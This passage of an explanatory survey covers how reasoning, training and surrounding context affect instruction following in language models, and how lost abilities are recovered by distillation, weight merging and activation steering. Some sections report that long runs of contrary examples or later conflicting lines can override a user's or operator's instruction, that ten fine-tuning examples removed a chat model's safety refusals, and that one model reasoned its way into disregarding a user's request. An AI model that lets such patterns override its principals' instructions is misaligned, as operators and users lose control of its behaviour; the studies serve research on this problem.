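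In one of these, the researchers made the 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. As they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight, the share of constraints it met on GSM8K problems fell steadily. But reasoning forced in this way may be unusually repetitive or confused.

In another experiment, they trained the same model further with RL and gave no reward to responses that exceeded a length limit. Before this training, the model passed 17.1% of MathIF prompts and averaged 36.1% on mathematics. Training with a limit of 1,000 tokens raised the pass rate to 19.1% but lowered the mathematics average to 28.7%. Training with a limit of 8,000 tokens lowered the pass rate to 14.3% and raised the mathematics average to 39.8%. The pass rate did not fall steadily as the limit increased, because it was slightly higher at 4,000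 tokens than at 2,000.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. The share of prompts Qwen3 32B passed rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, the share of individual constraints met rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%, and the share of problems solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The result for Qwen3 fits the explanation, though repeating a constraint also makes it more prominent, wherever the repetition appears.

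But a second study from May 2025, *When Thinking Fails* by Li, Yu and colleagues, found no meaningful correlation between the length of models' reasoning and how well they followed instructions. The study used general writing requests instead of mathematics, and most of the models had no special training in reasoning, so their reasoning was probably much shorter. Length may matter only once the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens.

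### When thinking step by step makes a model less obedient

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions contain constraints that depend on one another. Prompting 14 of the models to reason step by step lowered the ComplexBench scores of all 14 and the IFEval scores of 13. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

Models trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The large losses therefore come mainly from asking ordinary chat models to reason, and they are a poor estimate of how much reasoning weakens instruction following in models trained for it.

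The researchers also read more than 1,500 prompts to see where reasoning made a difference. It helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to repeat a request before naming a fashion company, did so only when it reasoned first. Reasoning hurt when the model focused on content and overlooked a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one. For example, some models added an English explanation to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

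To explain the losses, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the model pays to the constraints while it writes the answer. Let $C$ be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ places on token $j$ when the model produces token $t$, averaged over the layer's heads. For a model with $L$ layers, the constraint attention is

$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

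On most prompts, constraint attention during the answer was lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had led to a violation, especially in the early and middle layers.

Some of this drop is automatic. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens gives each of them 0.5%. After the model writes 800 more tokens of reasoning, each token gets 0.1%, whether or not the model still follows its instructions. The difference between successful and failed prompts is better evidence, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether restoring the attention would restore instruction-following.

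More attention to constraints isn't always better either. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and turned five features of its solution, such as its length and method, into explicit constraints. The model had already met every constraint without being asked, but it often failed when given the same problem with the constraints added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again solved an average of 91.4% of the problems it had solved before, across mathematics, code and questions that require several facts. GPT-4.1 mini again solved only 50.8% of the coding problems it had solved before. The models paid more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded.

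Part of this loss occurs because a model that solved a problem once won't always solve it again. Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints, and Qwen2.5 7B solved 92.7% of them again, compared with 86.5% with constraints. About half of its loss on mathematics therefore did not come from the constraints. The study still shows that the problem persisted in models from late 2025. Attention that goes to the constraints is not available for the task, which may be why models violate constraints when they pay them too little attention and give wrong answers when they pay them too much.

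### Four remedies for step-by-step reasoning

Li and colleagues tried four ways to restore the lost instruction-following: putting corrected examples in the prompt, having the model review and revise its answer, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The table gives IFEval scores.

| | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
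|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Examples made the Llama models much worse. The researchers had room for only four, taken from other models' outputs. Having the model review its answer worked well for stronger models on IFEval, but it requires a second pass and made 10 of 14 models worse on ComplexBench. Models that could decide whether to reason did so too often. Giving them this choice still improved every model on ComplexBench, but it did not help the two Llama models in the table on IFEval.

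Compared with reasoning on every prompt, the classifier gave the most consistent gains. But most models, including both Llamas, still scored lower on IFEval with the classifier than with no reasoning. A developer who cares only about simple constraints could do as well by turning reasoning off, without training a new classifier for each model. The classifier is more useful when some requests also need reasoning to get the content right, which these scores don't measure.

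### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control how a model reasons, perhaps to reduce cost or to read the reasoning in their own language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals or avoid commas.

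Six open-weight models followed the instruction 15.6% of the time when it applied to the separate reasoning text that precedes the answer, and 57.3% of the time when it applied to an explanation within the answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 scored highest in both places, at 25.0% and 78.7%. No model wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, so instructions can control some aspects of the reasoning text.

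Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because RL with verifiable rewards checks the final result and developers pay little attention to the form of the reasoning. It may also matter that the model could think freely before writing an answer that followed instructions, but had to follow instructions about its reasoning while still working on the problem. Models also followed instructions about reasoning less often on harder sets of questions, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning.

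Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Part of the gain came from the word limit, which was easier to meet because models tended to write less on the second attempt.

Fine-tuning helped too, but it lowered accuracy. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B so that it followed the instructions, then trained the model on 238 of these examples. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After training on another 715 examples, compliance was 44% and accuracy 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions came from a different source. The loss also resembles the forgetting that SFT on rewritten answers causes elsewhere.

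These figures describe open-weight models from 2025. Kwon and colleagues left out Claude and OpenAI's o-series because the companies didn't provide the full reasoning text. Without that text, users of those models can't check whether such an instruction worked either.

### A repeated pattern against an explicit instruction

The experiment with "USA" and "EU" is part of a larger May 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller of how many contrary examples it takes to override an instruction. A user first tells the assistant how to answer every question. The assistant then does something else for 1 to 50 turns, after which the model answers a new question itself. Some instructions are to answer with a fixed phrase, such as "The earth is round". Others set a task. For example, the user asks for each question to be translated into Russian, but the assistant's earlier turns give French. The study tested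 13 models, and the table shows eight of them. The first and third columns average over all numbers of contrary turns. The other columns give the number of contrary turns at which the model obeyed the instruction no more than half the time.

| | Fixed phrase, obeyed | Turns to 50% | Task, obeyed | Turns to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Over 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
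| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Llama 3.3 70B resisted longest on fixed phrases, still following the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns. On tasks, it had the highest average compliance, but GPT-5.2 stayed above 50% for longer. Newer or generally stronger models were not reliably more robust, and Camassa and Shiller have no explanation for Llama's lead. In a comparison of training stages, DPO raised OLMo 3.1 32B's compliance on tasks from 4% to 22%. The next stage, RL with verifiable rewards, did not raise it further, although developers usually train checkable constraints in that stage.

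GPT-5.2 stopped following the instruction after one turn with fixed phrases, but only after 43 turns with tasks. Two further conditions suggest that varied wording in the earlier answers helps models keep following the instruction. When three of the models had to label each question with one word, "science" or "humanities", they stopped following it as easily as with fixed phrases, although they had to read the question. When they had to write varied sentences on a set topic and ignore the question, they kept following it about as well as with tasks.

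A likely mechanism is copying by induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and raise the probability of whatever came next. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a few of these heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. Repeating an identical phrase in every turn gives these heads an exact match to copy, unlike varied answers. Camassa and Shiller didn't disable the heads in their experiment, so it remains a conjecture that induction heads explain their result.

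Compliance also depends on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but only 6% of the time when it was false or expressed the opposite. In the second case, the contrary examples matched what the model would normally prefer to say, so its low average on fixed phrases partly reflects its values as well as its susceptibility to patterns.

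Both models tested followed instructions much more often with reasoning. GPT-5.2 followed fixed-phrase instructions 64% of the time with reasoning, compared with 10% without it in one of the study's tables and 17% in another. On tasks, its rate rose from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 70B improved from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks. These results are the opposite of MathIF's, perhaps because the model usually restates the instruction in its reasoning, which puts another copy just before the answer, whereas in mathematics most of the reasoning is about the problem.

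Reasoning can also lead a model to disregard an instruction. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4's reasoning included the user's request for Russian, alternated between the two languages, and concluded that the user must have made a mistake. This conclusion has some basis, since a real user who let 43 wrong answers pass without complaint might well have been happy with French. Because of such cases, the study is better evidence of whether models follow instructions or patterns in the context than of how often they fail users in practice.

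Asking a model in advance whether it will comply is not a reliable check. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 13.8% of the time and did so 93.1% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed how often models complied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with fixed-phrase instructions fell from 41.2% to 14.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10.0% to 33.3%.

Ordinary surrounding text can also weaken an instruction, as contrary examples do. *Position, Role or Label?* (October 2026) tests prompts in which an operator, the developer who deploys a model, gives one instruction and a later line contradicts it. With only the conflicting lines in the prompt, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed the operator in 76% to 85% of cases. When realistic text surrounded the same lines, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, they did so in 46% to 70%. The later line prevailed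 more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. One possible reason is that the operator's rule had become a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt. The effect depends on the model, since surrounding text sometimes strengthened operator instructions that had been weak without it.

### Qwen3 and the cost of a thinking switch

Alibaba's Qwen team had to balance reasoning against control when it built models that could each answer with or without a chain of thought. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how the models switch between the two. Qwen fine-tuned its largest models on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, and the smaller models acquired both modes by learning from the larger ones. To turn reasoning off, the software starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, and the model has learned to answer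 directly after it.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for Qwen3 32B after each stage of training. The table shows the scores with thinking turned on. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the last two rows are Qwen's internal tests.

| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | After RL on reasoning | After adding the switch | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
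| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Length control | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The two later stages lowered scores by 2.4 points on hard mathematics and 2.7 on code, which the team accepted in exchange for a more versatile model. The exchange looks favourable, because IFEval rose by 12 points while the loss on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, amounts to less than one problem. Adding the switch accounts for most of the decline in mathematics, and general RL for most of the decline in code. The switch also became more dependable during general RL, with the score on a test that turns thinking on and off during a conversation rising from 88.7 to 98.9.

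In July 2025, three months after Qwen3's release, Qwen announced that it would train separate thinking and non-thinking models, instead of one combined model, to get the best quality from each, as ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reports. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both approaches at 30 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, the thinking model scored 85.0, up from 70.9 for the combined model with thinking on. The non-thinking model scored 61.3, up from 21.6 for the combined model with thinking off. On LiveCodeBench v6, scores rose from 57.4 to 66.0 with thinking and from 29.0 to 43.2 without it.

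These gains are far larger than the losses in the technical report, so removing the switch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The new versions had also received other training updates, and no published score isolates the effect of the split. Qwen has since returned to a hybrid design. Its 2026 documentation lists Qwen3.5 as a hybrid model, with thinking on by default and a setting to turn it off for each request. Separate training is one way to avoid the trade-off, but it requires a developer to maintain two models. RAIN-Merging is an attempt to get both abilities in one model by merging the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-following one.

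## Recovering lost abilities by distillation and by merging weights

A developer can often restore a lost ability with little compute if fine-tuning has only hidden it, but the model must relearn an ability that training has erased.

In 2023 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that a language model often still has an ability it seems to have forgotten. A model has to infer its task from the prompt. According to the summary of their result in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning skews this inference but leaves the ability in place, so a different prompt can bring it back. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5 models after further pretraining on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might add code to its reply or put the answer inside the code, which made the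 answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

If a prompt restores an ability, the model still had it, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because another prompt might have worked. Later studies therefore planted facts in a model and checked whether it still stored them.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

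To test whether the model still stored the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no information about another's, so the model could answer only from what it had already stored. The final model scored about 20% without retraining and 96% with it. The 150-step checkpoint scored nearly 100% after retraining. The final model had therefore kept most of the facts it seemed to have lost.

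A second experiment is less conclusive. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is a single general habit, so the model may have relearned it from the ten refusals.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how facts can become hidden. They used two groups of invented people whose answers didn't overlap, so a home town in group A never appeared in group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's set. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

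Suppose the model scores possible home towns for someone in group A and gives Boston, the right answer, 5 points, Denver 3 and Lyon 2. Training on new people, who all come from a set of towns that includes Lyon, then adds 4 points to every town in that set, whoever the question is about. Lyon now has the highest score, 6, but Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the 4 points makes Boston the top answer again.

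Palit and colleagues made this subtraction in a trained model. They split the change in the scores $z_a$ for each old fact $a$ after $t$ training steps into two parts,

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t),$$

where $c$ is the average change over old facts of the same type and $v_a$ is the change specific to that fact. Removing $c$ eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from $v_a$.

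The partial recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the model's activations to a fixed length. A large shared shift takes up most of that length and leaves little room for information about individual people. Early in training, suppressing this information helps because the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned their details, the shift suppresses those too, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear.

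In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, recall of old facts recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as randomly assigned employers for invented people. When the model instead learned who manufactured real products, its recall of old facts kept declining even after it had learned all the new ones. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the hints a product gives about its maker, which keep the shared shift useful.

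Editing the weights could still bring back most of the old facts. The edit split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions and removed the largest. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones than the unedited model had. The evidence from pretrained models is limited to this one small model and to factual recall, so it doesn't show how much of a loss in other abilities, such as instruction following, is hidden.

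### Using an earlier version as the teacher

If the weights still support a lost ability, a copy of the model from before the damage can help bring it back. On-policy distillation does this in three steps. The damaged model (the student) writes an answer to a prompt. The earlier version (the teacher) reads the answer and computes how probable it would have found each token. Training then makes tokens more likely if the teacher finds them more probable than the student does, and less likely if the teacher finds them less probable. The reward for token $y_t$ is

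$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$. If the teacher instead gave it 0.8, the reward is about 0.47. The average reward over the student's own tokens is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. RLHF uses the same divergence as a penalty alongside a reward, but here it is the whole objective.

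Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) applies the method to an assistant that must know a company's internal documents. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on the documents, either alone or mixed with chat data. For the chat data, they had the original Qwen3 8B answer general prompts from Tülu 3's dataset. They then distilled the original model into the trained one on the same kind of prompts, without the documents.

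| Qwen3 8B | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixture had lost on IFEval. But the mixture had already prevented most of the damage, and the table has no result for distilling the model that fell to 45%, so it doesn't show that distillation alone could repair a severe loss.

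Knowledge of the company also rose from 36% to 41%, although this stage of training contained nothing about it. The model may have stored more from the documents than it could express until it got better at answering questions, which would be another case of hidden knowledge.

The usual alternatives to distillation did worse. Mixing in chat data did not preserve the original IFEval score at any proportion. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still got worse at following instructions. Even SFT on Qwen3 32B's own unmodified answers lowered that model's IFEval score at every practical learning rate, much as Self-SFT damaged the smaller models in *Retaining by Doing*. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that chance differences between batches change the model a little at each update, so the stored answers gradually stop matching what it would write. In distillation, the teacher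 stays fixed, so training keeps moving the student toward the same behavior.

Distillation also takes less training than repeating the original RL. In a mathematics experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B Base with RL and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the RL-trained model in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL had taken, because distillation provides feedback on every token while RL gives one score per answer. But distillation can only pass on abilities the teacher model already has, so it is better suited to restoring an ability than to discovering a new one.

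### When self-distillation adds forgetting

A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains a model on new tasks using a copy of itself as the teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives extra material such as a correct solution or feedback. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026) compares SDPO with GRPO on models that learn mathematics, science, tool use and coding in that order.

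SDPO learned the first two tasks faster. After the mathematics stage, it scored 56.4% on AIME problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the original model. But by the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

This doesn't contradict the company-documents result, because the teachers are different. When the teacher is the model from before the damage, training the student to match it brings back the old behaviour. SDPO's teacher is given a particular solution and favours that solution's steps and layout, even when many other answers would be equally correct. The student copies these incidental habits at every token, which moves it further from its starting point than success on the task requires.

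SDPO reduced performance most on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) fell after training in every domain, whereas scores on very different tasks mostly improved. The researchers suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for the update to affect them but too different to benefit from it.

A moving teacher made SDPO less stable. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student's weights at every step, the model's performance fell to near zero after the third task. Another version moved the teacher 40% of the way every ten steps, which adds up to about the same amount, and held it fixed in between. In training on mathematics alone, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%. A steady target therefore seems to matter more than how much the teacher changes overall. Grading the written reasoning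 as well as the answer improved tool use, where the reasoning is short, but harmed mathematics and science, where it is long and includes many steps that have little effect on the result.

### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Developers can also undo part of a training run without any further training. If $\theta_0$ is the list of a model's weights before training and $\theta_1$ the list afterwards, weight averaging produces

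$$\theta_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

A weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4 when $\alpha = 0.5$. Varying $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a range of trade-offs from a single training run.

In the two-weight model used earlier to explain spillover, averaging has the same effect as stopping training early. It halves the update $(0.5, 0.5)$, which halves both the intended change and the side effect. Any advantage over early stopping must therefore come from something a linear model lacks.

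Lin and colleagues found such an advantage in 2023. They aligned OpenLLaMA 3B by repeatedly sampling several answers, keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuning on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily worsened, while common sense improved and then declined. They compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, LoRA and other methods, each at several settings. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the alignment data, though this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

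Their explanation is that the models before and after training rely on partly different features of the input, and any one feature can fail. An averaged model can use both sets, which helps when the old and new tasks need similar features. The tasks are most likely to need similar features in the lower layers, and averaging only those layers did improve both the reward and the older abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the model into blocks and chose a separate $\alpha$ for each, which improved the frontier further. They confirmed the result on Mistral 7B.

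*Denser ≠ Better* reports that averaging the SDPO model trained on mathematics with the original in equal parts raised its GPQA score from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original's 62.9%. A variant kept only the 16 largest directions of each weight change, at half strength. It cut the average loss outside mathematics from 0.93 points to 0.13, but AIME fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the largest direction hid old facts, whereas here the largest directions carried much of what the model had learned. Evidently, a developer can't judge from a direction's size alone whether to keep it.

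### Merging at every training step

A single average after training also gives back part of what alignment achieved. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, merged models from before and after preference training and recovered their benchmark scores, but scores for conversation on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval dropped significantly. They therefore moved the merging into training. Let $\tau$ be the change that SFT had made to the pretrained weights, and $\Delta\theta$ the update that preference training proposes at the current step. The new weights are

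$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau),$$

where $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero.

Despite its name, this rule pushes the model further in the direction SFT moved it, whereas averaging pulls the model back towards its SFT version. Because the push recurs at every step, $\alpha$ has to be small.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. The rule gave better overall results across 12 capability benchmarks and the two conversation tests than one-time merging and the penalties they tried. Unlike one-time merging, it can't repair a model whose training has finished.

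### When averaging doesn't help

*Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes averaging a model's weights with those of the original model as a common way to recover general skills, but one that few researchers have studied systematically. Existing results are mixed. Harmon and colleagues took three models of 7 billion parameters and averaged each one's weights with those of the model it came from. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance for Qwen2.5-Coder and severely lowered it for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

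Harmon and colleagues suspect that these weights had moved too far apart. Averaging two good models works only if the model halfway between them is also good. This is more plausible after a brief alignment run than after extensive training on code or reasoning. *CapTrack* (2026) compares several merging methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on legal text and concludes that none is likely to prevent forgetting without also limiting what the model learns.

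### Adding instruction following to a reasoning model

Merging can also combine abilities from two separately trained models. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make reasoning models follow instructions better. The method adds the weight change $\Delta = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, which turned a base model into an instruction-following one, to a reasoning model built on the same or a similar base.

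Simple addition can disturb the output format. A reasoning model writes a special token between its reasoning and its answer, but the instruction-following model has never used this token. After simple addition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left out the token in 6.4% of IFEval responses. The reasoning is then not separated from the answer, so the response can break a word limit or another constraint.

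RAIN-Merging first removes the part of $\Delta$ that would affect these markers. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $h$ into $Wh$, so adding $\Delta$ changes the output by $\Delta h$. Huang and colleagues ran the reasoning model on 150 examples and recorded the inputs $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that each matrix received at the marker tokens. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$, the projected change is

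$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\,(I - H H^{+}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. The result satisfies $\Delta^{\perp} h_t = 0$ for every recorded input. For example, if one row of $\Delta$ is $(0.3, 0.2)$ and the only marker input is $(1, 0)$, the projected row is $(0, 0.2)$. The output at the marker no longer changes, while an input of $(0, 1)$ still produces the full change of 0.2. The name "null-space projection" refers to the set of weight changes that have no effect on the recorded inputs.

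This is the same kind of projection as in gradient projection, but applied once to a finished weight change instead of repeatedly during training. The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs and treats each matrix separately, but it held up well in the complete model. Every IFEval response contained the marker, and the KL divergence around the markers was 0.0065, compared with 0.1224 after simple addition.

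The second step decides how strongly to apply the change in each part of the model. Using 365 instruction examples, Huang and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays to the instruction while the model writes text that the instruction governs ($a$) and text that it doesn't ($u$). Each head's share of the change is then multiplied by

$$\frac{a - \rho u}{1 + u},$$

kept within fixed limits, where $\rho$ sets the penalty for misplaced attention. Neither step requires gradients. The whole procedure took 21 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 120 minutes for SFT on the same examples.

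In the table, the second column averages scores on IFEval and three other instruction-following tests. The last column averages scores on mathematics, GPQA, code editing and creative writing.

| 7-billion-parameter models | IFEval | Instruction following | Mathematics | Reasoning and general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model | 70.4 | 52.9 | 47.3 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning model | 55.5 | 44.1 | 64.8 | 51.0 |
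| SFT on the same examples | 62.5 | 45.1 | 62.6 | 49.5 |
| Simple addition | 60.4 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 49.6 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.2 | 48.1 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

RAIN-Merging closed a little under half of the gap in instruction following, without the loss of reasoning that SFT and simple addition caused. The IFEval figure probably overstates the improvement, because Huang and colleagues built the 365 instruction examples from IFEval. The gains on the other three tests were 2.4 to 2.9 points.

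The improvement in reasoning is harder to explain, since the method isn't designed to produce it. Huang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better also improves the model's chain of thought. Several simpler merging methods also raised the GPQA score, so the projection can't be the only cause, but it does contribute. Removing it lowered the reasoning and general average from 55.6 to 52.4 and barely changed instruction following.

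Results were similar for models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At 32 billion, instruction following rose only from 56.1 to 56.9, and code editing fell slightly. The instruction-following model of that size scored only 57.1, so there was little to transfer.

On MathIF, which combines mathematics problems with constraints, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got both the answer and the constraints right on 20.5% of prompts after merging, up from 12.6%. The instruction-following model reached 19.8% without merging, three fewer of the 420 prompts. It met more constraints than the merged model and solved fewer problems, so on this test the merged model balances the two abilities differently but is barely better at doing both at once.

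## How activation steering works, and why stronger steering costs quality

Because activation steering doesn't change a model's weights, a developer can turn it up, down or off for each request. It requires few examples and adds little computation. But steering strongly enough to reliably change the model's behaviour often makes its answers worse.

### From paired prompts to a steering vector

As a model processes text, it keeps a vector for each token, a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, looked for the direction in these vectors that represents an instruction. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, such as a request for facts about a footballer with and without "ensuring the output is valid JSON". For each pair, they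 recorded the vector at the prompt's last token, at one layer. If $h_i^+$ is the vector with the instruction and $h_i$ the vector without it, the steering direction is the average difference, rescaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

To steer a new answer, they added this direction at the same layer for every token, multiplied by the steering strength $s$:

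$$h' = h + s\,u.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries and two pairs of prompts give the differences $(2, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$, because the second entries reflect the particular requests and cancel out. Scaling the average to length 1 gives the direction $(1, 0)$, and steering with strength 5 turns an activation of $(1, 2)$ into $(6, 2)$.

For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues adjusted the steering strength at every token. They measured how far activations normally lie along $u$ when the instruction is in the prompt, and added only what was missing. For example, if the normal value is 12 and a token is already at 5, the strength is 7. They chose the layer by trying several on separate prompts, and did not steer if no layer helped.

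### Length, format and single words

The experiments used four models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. When the prompt didn't mention the required format, the models met it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt stated the format, they met it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering raised the rate further for two of the four models.

Length is easier to adjust gradually. The researchers built a vector for brevity from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and asked Phi-3 for a film plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower. The answer had 324 words without steering, 203 at strength 10, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. The 23-word answer was a single sentence that still mentioned all three elements. On 200 other prompts that set a limit of one to five sentences, steering at strength 20 made Phi-3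 keep to the limit more often.

An average difference can represent only what the examples have in common. Steering did little to make the model follow an instruction to end with a given sentence, probably because the sentence was different in every prompt. Adding a vector for avoiding a word made the word more likely, because a prompt that forbids a word also mentions it. Subtracting a vector for including the word solved this.

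GPT-4o measured response quality by writing five yes-or-no questions about each request and checking the responses against them. Steering the model towards a format that the prompt didn't mention lowered quality slightly, about as much as requesting the format in the prompt without steering. But in a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

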